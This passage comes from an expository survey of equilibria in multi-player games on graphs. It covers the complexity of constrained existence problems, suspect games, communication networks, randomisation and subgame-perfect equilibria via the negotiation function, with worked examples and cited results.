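An NP-complete problem is in NP and is as hard as any problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP. Ummels and Wojtczak proved the mean-payoff result, and Brice proved the results in the last two rows.

Brihaye and colleagues also consider requirements on the players as a group. Deciding whether some equilibrium lets at least k players reach their targets within a given total number of moves is also NP-complete. Deciding whether some equilibrium has Pareto-optimal costs is NP-hard and may be harder still, because the obvious method guesses a good play and then has to rule out every better one.

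### Discounted sums and an open problem

The *target discounted-sum problem* is to decide, given rational numbers a, b, t and λ with 0 < λ < 1, whether there is an infinite sequence w₀, w₁, w₂, … of a's and b's such that w₀ + λw₁ + λ²w₂ + … = t.

Brice turns this into a question about equilibria with a game in which only player 1 makes choices. At each move, player 1 chooses whether player 2 receives a or b, and player 1 always receives nothing. Only player 1 can deviate, and deviating never improves player 1's payoff, so every profile is an equilibrium. An equilibrium that gives player 2 exactly t therefore exists if and only if the sequence does. To require exactly t, we set both of player 2's bounds to t. A more elaborate version of the game needs only one upper bound.

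Suppose the weights are 0 and 1, and we choose them in order from the front of the sequence. If the remaining target is r and the next weight is w, the target for the rest of the sequence is (r − w)/λ. With λ = 1/3, this is 3(r − w), so the target's denominator never grows. Only finitely many targets are then possible between 0 and the largest achievable sum, so the search must end or repeat a target.

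With λ = 2/5, each step multiplies by 5/2, and the denominator can double every time. Let t = 1/4. The largest achievable sum is 5/3, or 2/3 if the next weight is 0. So the next weight must be 0 when the target is at most 2/3 and 1 when it is at least 1, and no sequence works when the target is between those numbers. The first targets are 1/4, 5/8, 25/16, 45/32, 65/64 and 5/128. After eleven steps the target is 6445/8192, or about 0.787, so no sequence has sum 1/4. The first ten steps didn't show this, and for another t the search might go on forever without repeating a target.

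In *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025) connect the problem to several other areas of mathematics, including a variant of the Cantor set. This variant is made by starting with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly removing the middle fifth of every remaining interval. The calculation above also shows that the point 3/20 is removed in the twelfth round. They solve the problem for λ ≥ 1/2, where every target in the possible range can be reached, and for λ = 1/n. They can also decide whether an eventually periodic sequence reaches the target. In Brice's game, this is the case where the players have finite memory, so the unsolved part concerns equilibria that require infinite memory.

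Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) report in *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* that the general problem was still open in September 2026. They solve a version in which a random process with finitely many states generates the sequence, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is exactly t. They prove that sequences with infinitely many different remaining targets have total probability 0, so an algorithm can ignore them and keep track of finitely many targets.

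For discounted games, Brice gives a procedure that can confirm that no equilibrium meets the required payoff bounds. It builds up strategy profiles one history at a time and discards a partial profile as soon as its payoffs are certain to miss the bounds or some deviation is certain to be profitable. Because later moves matter less and less, either failure can be detected after finitely many moves. The procedure therefore eventually discards every candidate and stops if no suitable equilibrium exists, but runs forever if one does.

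### Energy games can simulate computers

In an *energy game*, each player starts with an energy level of 0, every move adds or subtracts a whole number, and a player loses if their level ever drops below 0. Brice proves that the constrained existence problem is undecidable for these games, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

The proof uses programs with two counters. Such a program can add 1 to a counter, or test whether a counter is 0 and subtract 1 if it is not. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts. Brice translates a program into a game with five players. Each counter has two players, whom I will call the reporter and the checker, and both players' energy levels equal the counter's value. The fifth player makes no choices and loses exactly when the program halts.

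At a test, the reporter chooses the branch for "zero" or the branch for "not zero". There are two ways to cheat:

- If the counter is 0 and the reporter chooses "not zero", subtracting 1 makes the reporter lose. The reporter could have won by looping forever at the start, so this is not an equilibrium.
- If the counter is positive and the reporter chooses "zero", the checker can take a side exit that costs one unit of energy. The checker can afford it and wins, but would have lost if the program had halted.

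If the reporter truthfully reports a zero, the checker cannot profit by taking the exit. Therefore, an equilibrium in which the fifth player loses exists exactly when the program halts.

For energy games, one can confirm that a suitable equilibrium exists, but not that none does. Brice shows that for every equilibrium of an energy game there is a finite-memory equilibrium with the same winners. A computer can therefore go through all finite-memory profiles and will eventually find a suitable equilibrium if one exists.

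### What randomness changes

Ummels proves that in win-or-lose games without chance, if some equilibrium meets bounds of 0 and 1 on the players' winning probabilities, so does one with non-random strategies. This fails for bounds in between. Suppose player 1 wins whatever happens and chooses between two end points, only one of which is a win for player 2. By randomising, player 1 can give player 2 any winning probability from 0 to 1, and the result is always an equilibrium.

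Ummels and Wojtczak proved that the constrained existence problem for mean-payoff games, which is NP-complete with non-random strategies, becomes undecidable if players may randomise. They also proved the problem undecidable for games that have chance vertices and payoffs only at end points. Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini note in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025) that ten players are enough for this second result, and that the problem remains undecidable if players may not randomise.

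If players must use memoryless strategies, the problem is decidable but difficult. It is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The equilibrium may also require irrational probabilities, even with four players. Asadi and colleagues therefore allow a small error. If an exact memoryless equilibrium exists within the bounds, their algorithm finds a memoryless profile that misses the bounds by at most ε and in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

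The algorithm guesses the probabilities and then checks each player's best reply, using a subroutine that can solve problems in NP. In an example with five players, an exact equilibrium needs doubly exponentially small probabilities, on the scale of 1/2^(2ⁿ), which take exponentially many digits to write as ordinary fractions. Asadi and colleagues instead store a few leading digits and an exponent, as computers do with floating-point numbers, and prove that the rounding has little effect. The problem remains NP-hard even when some error is allowed.

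Another way to make the problem decidable is to change how players judge lotteries. Brice shows that the problem stays undecidable with the entropic risk measure but becomes NP-complete if every player is an extreme pessimist or an extreme optimist. If all of them are extreme optimists, it can be solved in polynomial time. There is no limit on the number of players or their memory. Extreme players care only about which results are possible, so the exact probabilities that make the other versions hard no longer matter. This is a strong assumption, since few people ignore the difference between a risk of one in a million and a risk of one half. Brice suggests that pessimism suits a system that must never fail, such as a dam, and that optimism suits a hacker who can try again as often as they like.

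### Two Provers and a Challenger

When automata define the players' preferences, a game may have no equilibrium. In an example from Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, which works like the earlier 1/n game, a single player wants to reach a target as late as possible but would rather reach it than not. It is therefore worth asking again whether a game has any equilibrium, even without a required result.

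We can test a proposed lasso with one parity game per player. Each position in the game records the vertex under the token and the state of the automaton that compares the lasso with the play so far. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin place this test in NP ∩ coNP. The rest of the test takes polynomial time, so solving the parity games with the algorithm of Lu and colleagues makes the whole test polynomial. The test needs a proposed play because whether a deviation is profitable can depend on how the original play would have continued.

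Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin solve this by building both plays at once in a game with three new players:

1. Prover 1 proposes the equilibrium play ρ, one edge at a time.
2. At each edge, the Challenger either accepts or moves elsewhere on behalf of the vertex's owner, say player i.
3. After such a move, the Challenger continues to play for player i, and Prover 2 plays for the coalition. Together they produce a second play ρ′.
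4. Meanwhile, Prover 1 continues to build ρ without knowing whether the Challenger has deviated.

The Provers win if the Challenger never deviates or if player i does not prefer ρ′ to ρ.

In the ring, let Prover 1 propose a s s s …, and let the Challenger move from a to b on behalf of player 1. Prover 2 then moves from b to c and from c to u. Player 1's automaton reads the pairs (a, a), (s, b), (s, c), (s, u) and so on. Player 1 does not prefer u to s, so the Provers win.

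To prevent cheating, Prover 1 must not know when the Challenger deviates. Suppose Prover 1 plans the play a b c u u u …, which no equilibrium produces, and the Challenger moves from a to s instead. Player 1 gets 1 rather than 0, so the deviation is profitable. If Prover 1 knew about it, they could change the plan at c, send the token back to a and circle forever. The deviation would then look unprofitable, because circling would have given player 1 a payoff of 3.

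An equilibrium exists exactly when Prover 1 has a strategy, based only on what Prover 1 can see, such that Prover 2 has a winning reply to every strategy of the Challenger. To decide this, the algorithm converts the game into a two-player parity game whose positions track everything that might be happening out of Prover 1's sight. This makes the new game very large, so the running time is exponential in the size of the arena and doubly exponential in the number of players. The problem is PSPACE-hard even with one player.

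The same method handles bounds on the result. Each player's bound is a lasso that the equilibrium play must improve on, and additional automata check this while Prover 1 builds ρ. If a suitable equilibrium exists, the parity game also yields one with finite-memory strategies.

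## What if the others cannot tell who deviated, or cannot act as one?

So far, only one player has moved at a time. When a player deviated, the others knew who it was, and together they could do anything a single opponent could do. When several players move at once, the others may not know who deviated, and they may not be able to do everything a single opponent could.

### Simultaneous moves

In a *concurrent game*, all players choose an action at every vertex without knowing the others' choices, and their actions together determine the next vertex. A turn-based game is the special case in which at most one player has more than one action at each vertex. Bouyer and colleagues give the example of two users who share a wireless channel, each with enough energy for one transmission. In every time slot, each user transmits or waits, and if both transmit at once, neither message gets through.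 In the equilibria, they transmit in different slots and both succeed.

Matching pennies can be played as a concurrent game on a graph. At v, players 1 and 2 each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the token moves to x and player 1 wins; otherwise it moves to y and player 2 wins. As in the matrix version, the loser could always have won by showing the other side, so there is no equilibrium in non-random strategies.

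The coalition games are not determined, since each player's lower value at v is 0 and their upper value is 1. An equilibrium play must give each player at least their upper value, but no play gives both players 1.

If both players toss fair coins, each wins with probability 1/2 and neither can do better, so randomising restores an equilibrium here. Randomising may not be enough in a game with no last round. Suppose that player 1 wants to run home and player 2 has a single snowball. In each round, player 1 hides or runs, and player 2 throws or waits. Player 1 loses by running into a throw, or by hiding forever while player 2 waits, and wins in every other case. If player 1 runs with probability 1% in each round, player 1 wins with probability at least 99%, and a smaller positive chance of running gives a better guarantee. But player 1 cannot guarantee a win with probability 1, because player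 2 can throw in the first round in which player 1 might run. Player 1 can improve on any winning probability below 1, and player 2 can prevent a probability of exactly 1, so there is no exact equilibrium.

### One reaction for several suspects

Even when the others have a suitable threat against each player, they may not know which threat to carry out. Here is a game with three players in which this happens (strategies are non-random again until further notice):

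- At v, players 1 and 2 each show a bit, 0 or 1, at the same time. The token goes to h if the bits are equal and to x if they differ.
- At x, player 3 moves to p or q.
- At h, p and q, the token stays forever.

Player 3 always gets 0. The other two get the following payoffs:

| End point | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 1 |
| p | 0 | 2 |
| q | 2 | 0 |

Suppose players 1 and 2 both plan to show 0, which sends the token to h. Player 3 should answer with p if player 1 shows 1 instead, and with q if player 2 does. If player 3 sees the bits, it can respond this way, and the plan is then an equilibrium.

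If player 3 sees only the vertices that the token visits, both deviations produce the history v x. Player 3 must then choose the same exit in both cases, and that exit gives one of the two suspects a payoff of 2 instead of 1. So no equilibrium ends in h. None ends in p or q either, since the player who gets 0 there could change their bit and get 1 at h. This game therefore has no non-random equilibrium.

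From x, players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 to 0, and players 1 and 3 can hold player 2 to 0. But player 3 cannot tell which of the other two deviated, and so does not know which one to punish. Analysing each coalition game separately would not reveal this problem.

Whether players see actions or only vertices depends on the application. Bouyer and colleagues assume that players see only vertices, because components of a distributed system may be able to observe only the effects of each other's actions. Their model also covers visible actions, since one can record the last joint move in the vertex.

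### The suspect game

To handle uncertainty about the culprit, Bouyer and colleagues turn the question into a two-player, turn-based game. Given a play π, a player called Eve tries to show that π is an equilibrium outcome, and a player called Adam tries to refute this. Each position consists of a vertex and a set P of suspects, which contains everybody at the start. A round has three steps:

1. Eve proposes a joint move m, with one action for each player.
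2. Adam picks the next vertex v′. If he picks the vertex to which m leads, he *obeys*.
3. A player stays in P only if they could have brought the token to v′ by changing their own action in m while everyone else followed the proposal.

If Adam obeys, P does not change, because each player's possible deviations include keeping the same action. P can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. Eve wins if no player who remains in P prefers the resulting play to π.

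The play π is an equilibrium outcome exactly when Eve can propose moves that produce π while Adam obeys, and can still win if he stops obeying at any point. This works because a player remains a suspect throughout a play exactly when that player could have produced it by deviating alone from Eve's proposals. Eve has only one proposal for each position, so her response to a deviation has to deter all the remaining suspects at once.

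In the game above, let π be the play that goes from v to h. Eve proposes that both players show 0, and Adam picks x. Player 3 had no influence at v, so P is now {1, 2}. Adam wins whether Eve then proposes p or q, because player 2 is better off than in π if she proposes p, and player 1 is if she proposes q.

Now add a vertex w. Player 3 can also move from x to w, where player 1 moves the token either to h or back to x. This gives Eve a way to win:

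| Vertex | Suspects | Eve proposes | Adam picks | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1, 2, 3 | Players 1 and 2 show 0 | x | 1, 2 |
| x | 1, 2 | Player 3 moves to w | w | 1, 2 |
| w | 1, 2 | Player 1 moves to h | x | 1 |
| x | 1 | Player 3 moves to p | p | 1 |

Player 1 ends up with 0 instead of 1. If Adam had obeyed at w, the token would have gone to h, where neither suspect gets more than planned. Player 3 never has to find out who showed the wrong bit. Sending the token to w on the first visit to x and to p on the second is enough, because only player 1 could have brought it back to x.

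Adam could also have picked p on the first visit to x, where Eve had proposed w. Only player 3 could have caused that move, and player 3 was no longer a suspect, so P would have become empty and Eve would have won. At least two players would have had to deviate, and a Nash equilibrium only has to rule out profitable deviations by a single player.

In a turn-based game, the first deviation leaves exactly one suspect, the player who owns the vertex where it occurs. The rest of the suspect game is then the coalition game against that player, so the earlier test is a special case.

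### What hidden actions cost

Bouyer and colleagues show that the suspect game has only polynomially many reachable positions if the input lists the result of every joint move, even though there are 2ⁿ possible sets of suspects among n players. If k players are suspects after a deviation, each of them had at least two actions, so the list has at least 2ᵏ entries. This argument fails when the moves are described more compactly, and the constrained existence problem becomes PSPACE-hard even for reachability, safety and Büchi objectives.

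With parity objectives and explicitly listed moves, the constrained problem is NP-complete in turn-based games, and it is still in NP with simultaneous moves if the players see each other's actions. If they see only vertices, the problem is complete for a class that is probably larger than NP, the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with one batch of queries to an NP oracle.

Simultaneous moves also make it hard to decide whether a game has any equilibrium. Suppose we want to know whether player i wins in some equilibrium. We add a player j, who wins exactly when play enters the original game, and a new starting vertex where i and j play matching pennies. If the coins match, the token goes to a sink where i wins and j loses. Otherwise the original game begins. No equilibrium ends in the sink, because j could switch its choice of heads or tails and enter the original game.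 If play enters the original game and i loses there, i could switch in the same way and win in the sink, so that isn't an equilibrium either. The new game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one that i wins. Repeating this for several players reduces the question of whether some equilibrium makes all of them win to the question of whether any equilibrium exists.

Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, asks instead for equilibria that are good for the players as a group. One version of the problem requires at least k winners, whoever they are:

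| Objective | Given bounds, turn-based | Given bounds, simultaneous moves | At least k winners, simultaneous moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Parity | NP-complete | Complete for one batch of NP questions | NP-hard, and solvable with one batch of NP questions |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

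Requiring k winners is therefore no harder than specifying which players win. Adapting the algorithm for given bounds mostly means changing one step so that it counts the winners of the guessed play.

Bhaduri also considers Pareto-optimal equilibria, meaning here that no play has all the same winners and at least one more. For reachability objectives, the paper concludes that finding one is NP-hard and can be done in polynomial time with an NP oracle. I don't think either proof works as written. The hardness proof uses a game in which every profile is an equilibrium, and such a game always has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, whether or not the formula it encodes is satisfiable. The algorithm compares the number of winners, which is a different criterion. Suppose player 1 chooses between an end point where only player 1 wins and another where only players 2 and 3 win. Choosing the first is a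 Pareto-optimal equilibrium, but the algorithm rejects it because the other play has more winners.

### Who sees whom

Players can also see the actions of only some of the others and pass on what they see. Bouyer and Thomasset (2019), in *Nash Equilibria in Games over Graphs Equipped with a Communication Mechanism*, study this case using a network of players. Every player sees the vertices. An arrow from one player to another means that the second also sees the first one's actions and receives the messages sent with them.

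Their example has five players, numbered 0 to 4, who all choose α or β at the vertex v₀:

- If everybody chooses α, the token goes to v₁ and then returns to v₀.
- If exactly one of players 2, 3 and 4 chooses β and everybody else chooses α, the token goes to v₁′ and then returns to v₀.
- If player 0, player 1 or both choose β, the token goes to v₂, v₃ or v₄ and stays there. Which of the three it is depends only on which of these two players chose β.
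- In all other cases, the token goes to v₀′, which would give players 2, 3 and 4 a payoff of 3 each. No single player can bring this about if the others choose α.

Players 0 and 1 always get 0, so they never have a reason to deviate. The others get these payoffs:

| Play | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits v₁ infinitely often | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Visits v₁ finitely often and v₁′ infinitely often | 2 | 2 | 2 |
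| Ends in v₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ends in v₃ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ends in v₄ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose every player is meant to choose α forever. Players 2, 3 and 4 can each raise their payoff from 1 to 2 by always choosing β at v₀. To deter them, players 0 and 1 have to send the token to the vertex labelled with the deviator's number. If they choose the wrong vertex, the deviator still gets 2.

Whether they can pick the right one depends on the network. Bouyer and Thomasset compare three:

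| Network | If player 4 deviates | If player 3 deviates | If player 2 deviates | Can the plan be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Player 0 sees it and tells player 1 | Player 4 sees it and tells player 0, who tells player 1 | Nobody reports anything, so players 0 and 1 infer that it was player 2 | Yes |
| Second | Player 0 sees it and tells player 1 | Player 0 sees it and tells player 1 | As in the first network | Yes |
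| Third | Player 0 sees it and tells player 1 | Players 0 and 1 cannot tell whether it was player 2 or player 3 | Players 0 and 1 cannot tell whether it was player 2 or player 3 | No |

In the first network, news about player 3 has to pass through two other players before it reaches player 1. This delay is harmless because the token keeps returning to v₀ and the payoffs depend only on the long run. In an arena where the token soon enters a region it cannot leave, the same message might arrive too late.

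Bouyer and Thomasset prove that if an equilibrium achieves certain payoffs, then so does one in which the players communicate by a simple rule. The players send nothing while the token follows the plan. When it leaves the plan, everyone who saw the culprit's action announces the culprit's name, and everyone who hears a name repeats it. The culprit may lie, but in this model anyone who receives a player's messages also sees that player's actions, so the lie reaches only players who saw the deviation.

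Such equilibria can be found by extending the suspect game so that each position also records what each player would know if a given suspect were guilty. Eve may propose a different joint move for each suspect, but a player who cannot tell two cases apart must have the same action in both. In the first network, after one deviation to v₁′, player 0 already knows whether player 4 deviated, but player 1 still has to act the same way for all three suspects. The extended game has polynomial size for any fixed number of players.

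Lies are more dangerous if a player can accuse an innocent neighbour. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies repeated games in which players see only their neighbours' actions and talk only to them. Under a standard condition on the payoffs, a folk theorem holds for patient players if the network is *2-connected*, meaning it stays connected if any one player is removed. In the protocol, players attach random numbers to their messages as a kind of signature and report neighbours they catch lying. Benso credits Renault and Tomala with showing that the theorem can fail in any network that is not 2-connected. In such a network, a single player may be the only link between the witnesses and some of the punishers.

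Bouyer and Thomasset's first network would fail this condition because player 1 hears only from player 0. The plan in that example still works because player 0 has nothing to gain from staying silent. A folk theorem has to cover all payoff functions, including those that would give player 0 a reason to stay silent.

### Separate coins are weaker than a shared one

Suppose the others know who deviated and want to punish that player by choosing their moves at random. In a turn-based game, they can do this as well as a single opponent could, because only one of them moves at a time. When they move simultaneously, how well they can punish depends on whether they can correlate their random choices.

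Suppose players 2 and 3 each pick a bit while player 1 picks L or R. Player 1 loses only by picking L against 00 or R against 11. If players 2 and 3 share a coin that player 1 cannot see, they can play 00 on heads and 11 on tails. Player 1 then wins with probability 1/2, whether player 1 picks L or R. The coalition cannot do better, since player 1 can also toss a coin to choose between L and R, which wins with probability at least 1/2 against every pair of bits.

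Now suppose the two toss separate coins. Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 2 and 3 pick 0. Then L loses with probability pq, and R loses with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these two probabilities is

p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) ≤ 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16,

so they cannot both be greater than 1/4. Player 1 therefore always has a choice that wins with probability at least 3/4. Two fair coins hold player 1 to exactly 3/4, but half of the time they produce 01 or 10, against which player 1 cannot lose.

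Because of this gap, the one-opponent test can accept a play that no equilibrium produces. Suppose a win in this game is worth 1 and a loss 0, and player 1 can take an exit worth 0.6 instead of playing. A single opponent could hold player 1 to 0.5, so the test accepts the play in which player 1 exits. But if players 2 and 3 can only randomize independently, then whatever they plan, player 1 can get at least 0.75 by staying, so no equilibrium has player 1 exiting for certain.

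With separate coins, the game is not determined. If player 1 commits first, player 1 can guarantee only 1/2, because the coalition can reply with 00 or 11, whereas if the coalition commits first, it can hold player 1 only to 3/4. The minimax theorem rules out such a gap against a single opponent in a finite matrix game, but it relies on the opponent being able to mix any two plans. Players 2 and 3 can agree to both pick 0 or to both pick 1, but without a shared coin they cannot play each of these plans half of the time.

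*Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies a team of players who use private coins and try to bring the token to a target against one opponent. A coalition faces this task when it punishes a player with a safety objective. If the team can win with more than a given probability, it can do so with strategies that ignore the past. Deciding whether it can exceed that probability is NP-hard, but no harder than deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Deciding whether the team can win with probability 1 is NP-complete.

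Private coins can also make the best result unattainable. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) gives an example in which a team of two fails for good if both players take an action c, so they want to choose at random which one takes it. They can reach their goal with probability 1 if they share a coin, but can only get arbitrarily close to 1 with private coins. A coalition in this position has no optimal punishment, so a player whose planned payoff exactly equals the limit can still profit by deviating. *Dicey Games* (2026) considers an intermediate case, in which a team has several random sources, each visible to only some members. In one example, each pair in a team of three shares a die that the third member cannot see.

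### Departures that leave no trace

Random strategies also make deviations harder to detect. Suppose the plan is for a player to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability in every round, but the player always chooses 0. After ten rounds, the others have seen ten 0s, which would happen with probability 1/1024 if the player were following the plan. The evidence grows with time but never becomes conclusive, so if the others punish a player after a long run of 0s, they will sometimes punish one who followed the plan.

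If the others can see actions, they will notice when a player takes one to which the plan assigns probability 0. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) uses this in a proof about extreme pessimists, who judge a lottery by its worst possible result. When a player takes such an action, the others switch to a punishing strategy. Deviations that use only permitted actions do not trigger the switch, so the proof needs a separate argument for them.

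Bouyer and colleagues acknowledge that the suspect game does not extend easily to random strategies, because it is unclear how to define the suspects when any permitted action might be a deviation. Even if it did, it could not provide a general method for deciding which equilibria exist, because the constrained problem is undecidable with random strategies.

### Bidding for the right to move

In some games with simultaneous choices, the coalition argument still works without randomness. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity*, by Guy Avni and Fatima Murra, studies games in which each player has a budget of whole coins. In each turn, all players bid at once. The highest bidder moves the token and pays the bid to the other players in equal shares, up to rounding.

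Whether such a game is determined depends on how it breaks ties. In one of Avni and Murra's examples, four players have one coin each, and players 1 and 2 want to move the token to a target while players 3 and 4 want to prevent it. When two players tie, 1 beats 4, 4 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. If one member of each side bids, the result is as follows:

| | Player 3 bids | Player 4 bids |
|---|---|---|
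| Player 1 bids | Players 3 and 4 win | Players 1 and 2 win |
| Player 2 bids | Players 1 and 2 win | Players 3 and 4 win |

This is matching pennies again. Bidding with both coins or with none does not help either side, so neither has a winning strategy.

The circle disappears if every vertex has a fixed ranking of the players, and the highest-ranked of the top bidders wins a tie. Under this rule, Avni and Murra prove that all such games with Muller objectives are determined for every division of the players into two sides. Only the highest bid and the winning bidder affect what happens next, so a side loses nothing by having only one member bid. The proof shows that in every auction, one side has a bid it could announce in advance and still win the game.

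An equilibrium in non-random strategies always exists for these objectives, and the proof uses the coalition games. In this equilibrium, a player who cannot yet force a win bids the highest amount that would lead to a winning position if the bid succeeded, or 0 if there is no such amount. If the bid fails, neither a higher nor a lower one would have helped. The players see all the bids, so they know whom to punish after a deviation.

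One opponent can represent the coalition here, but must keep the members' budgets separate. Suppose player 1 has 3 coins, wins all ties, and needs to win one of two auctions against players 2 and 3, who have 4 coins each. Player 2 wins the first auction with a bid of 4, which is split equally between the other two and leaves the players with 5, 0 and 6 coins. Player 3 then wins the second with a bid of 6. A single opponent with one budget of 8 coins would lose. To win the first auction, it would have to bid at least 4, all of which would go to player 1. Player 1 would then have at least 7 coins against at most 4, and would win the second auction.

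The separate budgets also make these games hard to solve. If the number of players can grow with the size of the game, deciding whether a given side can win is PSPACE-hard even for reachability objectives and small budgets, whereas the two-player problem is in NP ∩ coNP even for very large budgets. The hardness proof encodes the truth value of each variable in a formula by which of two players is paid a coin. Avni and Murra show that the two sides' values also agree for mean-payoff objectives, but whether these mean-payoff games always have a Nash equilibrium is still open.

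## What does a Nash equilibrium fail to rule out?

Under (s, c, u), player 1 leaves the ring for s because the token would otherwise go through b and c to u. But player 2 gets 1 instead of 0 by moving from b to t. If player 1 expects that move, player 2's threat to move to c no longer gives player 1 a reason to leave. A Nash equilibrium can depend on such a *non-credible threat*, a punishment that the punisher would rather not carry out when the time comes.

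### Equilibrium after every history

The usual remedy is to require a Nash equilibrium after every history. For a profile σ, let σ|h be the strategies it prescribes after the history h. The profile is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if σ|h is a Nash equilibrium of the game that continues from h, for every history h from the starting vertex. Brice credits the concept to Selten, who defined it in 1965.

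No subgame-perfect equilibrium of the ring has an outcome that ends in s. Suppose one did, and let player 1 always move to b instead of leaving. There are three possibilities:

- If player 2 moves to t at some point, player 1 gets 2 instead of 1.
- If players 2 and 3 keep returning the token to a, player 1 circles forever and gets 3.
- If player 3 moves to u at some point, player 1 gets 0 and the deviation fails. But just before that, player 2 moved from b to c and got 0, although t would have paid 1. The profile is therefore not an equilibrium after the history that ends at this b.

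The profile (b, t, u) does survive, because the players who make its threats have an interest in carrying them out. At c, player 3 prefers u to a, because from a the token would go on to t. At b, player 2 prefers t to c, because from c the token would go on to u. The profile (b, c, a) survives because no player can get more than 3. From a, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces either a b t t t … or endless circling.

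The same test rules out one equilibrium in Brice's example of the document that two people can sign. In this *two-signatures game*, Adélaïde goes first and Barthélémy second, and each gets a payoff of 1 if both sign and 0 otherwise. The equilibrium in which neither ever signs depends on Barthélémy refusing even after Adélaïde has signed, when signing would raise his payoff from 0 to 1. Only the profile in which both sign is subgame-perfect.

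### Threats that bind

One reply is that players cannot always reconsider. If strategies are programs fixed in advance, player 2's program will move to c however much this lowers player 2's payoff, and player 1 is better off leaving for s. This argument requires player 1 to know the program and player 2 to be unable to replace it after the deviation.

Such a commitment can help the player who makes it. Suppose that player 2's program always moves to c, while players 1 and 3 choose freely but must be in a subgame-perfect equilibrium with each other. Whenever player 3 returns the token to a, player 1 can secure 1 by leaving, so the rest of the play does not end in u. It must end in s or circle forever, which gives player 3 at least 2, more than the 1 available at u. Player 3 therefore always returns the token, and player 1 stays on the ring to get 3. Player 2 is thus guaranteed 3 by giving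 up the option of t. If players 1 and 3 only have to be in a Nash equilibrium with each other, player 3 can still threaten to move to u, and player 2 is guaranteed only 2.

*Rational synthesis* is the problem of finding such commitments. A designer fixes the strategy of one player, called Leader, and wants Leader's payoff to exceed a given threshold in every equilibrium among the others. Brice notes that restricting Leader to finite memory makes sense if the strategy stands for a program. So (s, c, u) is more plausible when the strategies represent deployed code than when they represent the plans of people or companies that can change their minds.

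### The negotiation function

Histories cannot be checked one by one, because there are infinitely many. *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2021) gives a test that again treats the other players as a single opponent of player i, but lets this coalition punish player i only in ways that meet its members' own requirements.

A *requirement* λ assigns to each vertex the lowest payoff its owner will accept from there. A play is *λ-consistent* if, from every vertex it visits, the rest of the play gives that vertex's owner at least this much. A coalition strategy is *λ-rational* if, after every history that can arise under it, a λ-consistent continuation is still possible. In other words, the players who punish player i must always be able to hope that player i will from then on play so that everyone gets what they require.

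The *negotiation function* turns λ into a new requirement. For a vertex v of player i,

nego(λ)(v) = inf over λ-rational σ₋ᵢ of [ sup over σᵢ of fᵢ(⟨σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ⟩) ],

where play starts at v. If the coalition has no λ-rational strategy, nego(λ)(v) is +∞.

Start with the requirement −∞ at every vertex, which demands nothing. The coalition may then use any strategy, so the function returns the ordinary value valᵢ(v). Applying it repeatedly to the ring gives these requirements:

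| | Player 1 at a | Player 2 at b | Player 3 at c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| After one application | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After two | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After three | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The second application raises the requirement at a because player 2 now requires at least 1 from b. The coalition can no longer move the token from b through c to u, where player 2 would get 0. It has to let the token go to t or return it to a, so player 1 can get at least 2 by staying on the ring. The requirements at b and c stay at 1 because the punishers can carry out their threats there and still get what they require. For example, player 3 can still deter player 2 by moving from c to u, which gives player 3 the required 1.

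A third application changes nothing, so the last row is a *fixed point*. A play that ends in s gives player 1 a payoff of only 1, which is below the requirement of 2 at a. The plays a b t t t … and a b c a b c … meet all the requirements, which agrees with the direct argument. In the two-signatures game, the first application sets Adélaïde's requirement to 0 and sets Barthélémy's to 1 once Adélaïde has signed. The second raises Adélaïde's requirement to 1, because Barthélémy can no longer threaten to refuse.

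Brice and colleagues prove that, in every mean-payoff game, a play is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when it is λ-consistent for some fixed point λ. The theorem also holds for other prefix-independent payoffs if the coalition can always attain the infimum in the definition.

An equilibrium gives a fixed point if we let λ(v) be the lowest payoff that the owner of v receives under the equilibrium after any history ending at v. Every play the equilibrium prescribes then meets the requirement λ, and its threats hold each deviating player down to that requirement. Conversely, a fixed point gives an equilibrium if the players use threats that are themselves λ-consistent. If a punisher deviates from the punishment, the others can respond with another λ-consistent threat, and so on after every history.

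### A game that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium

Mean-payoff games always have Nash equilibria but may have no subgame-perfect one. Bruyère and colleagues recall a two-player example. The token moves back and forth between x and y. At x, player 1 can take an exit to p, and at y, player 2 can take an exit to q. Player 1 likes q best and endless play least, while player 2 likes endless play best and p least. We can express this with the following payoffs:

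| | Ends in p | Ends in q | Never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 gets | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Player 2 gets | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The negotiation function shows what goes wrong:

1. Each player can secure 1 by taking their own exit, so both requirements start at 1.
2. If player 2 never exits, the token ends in p, where player 2 gets 0, or play never ends and player 1 gets 0. Neither result meets the requirements, so player 2 must exit sooner or later. Player 1 can wait for this, and the requirement at x rises to 2.
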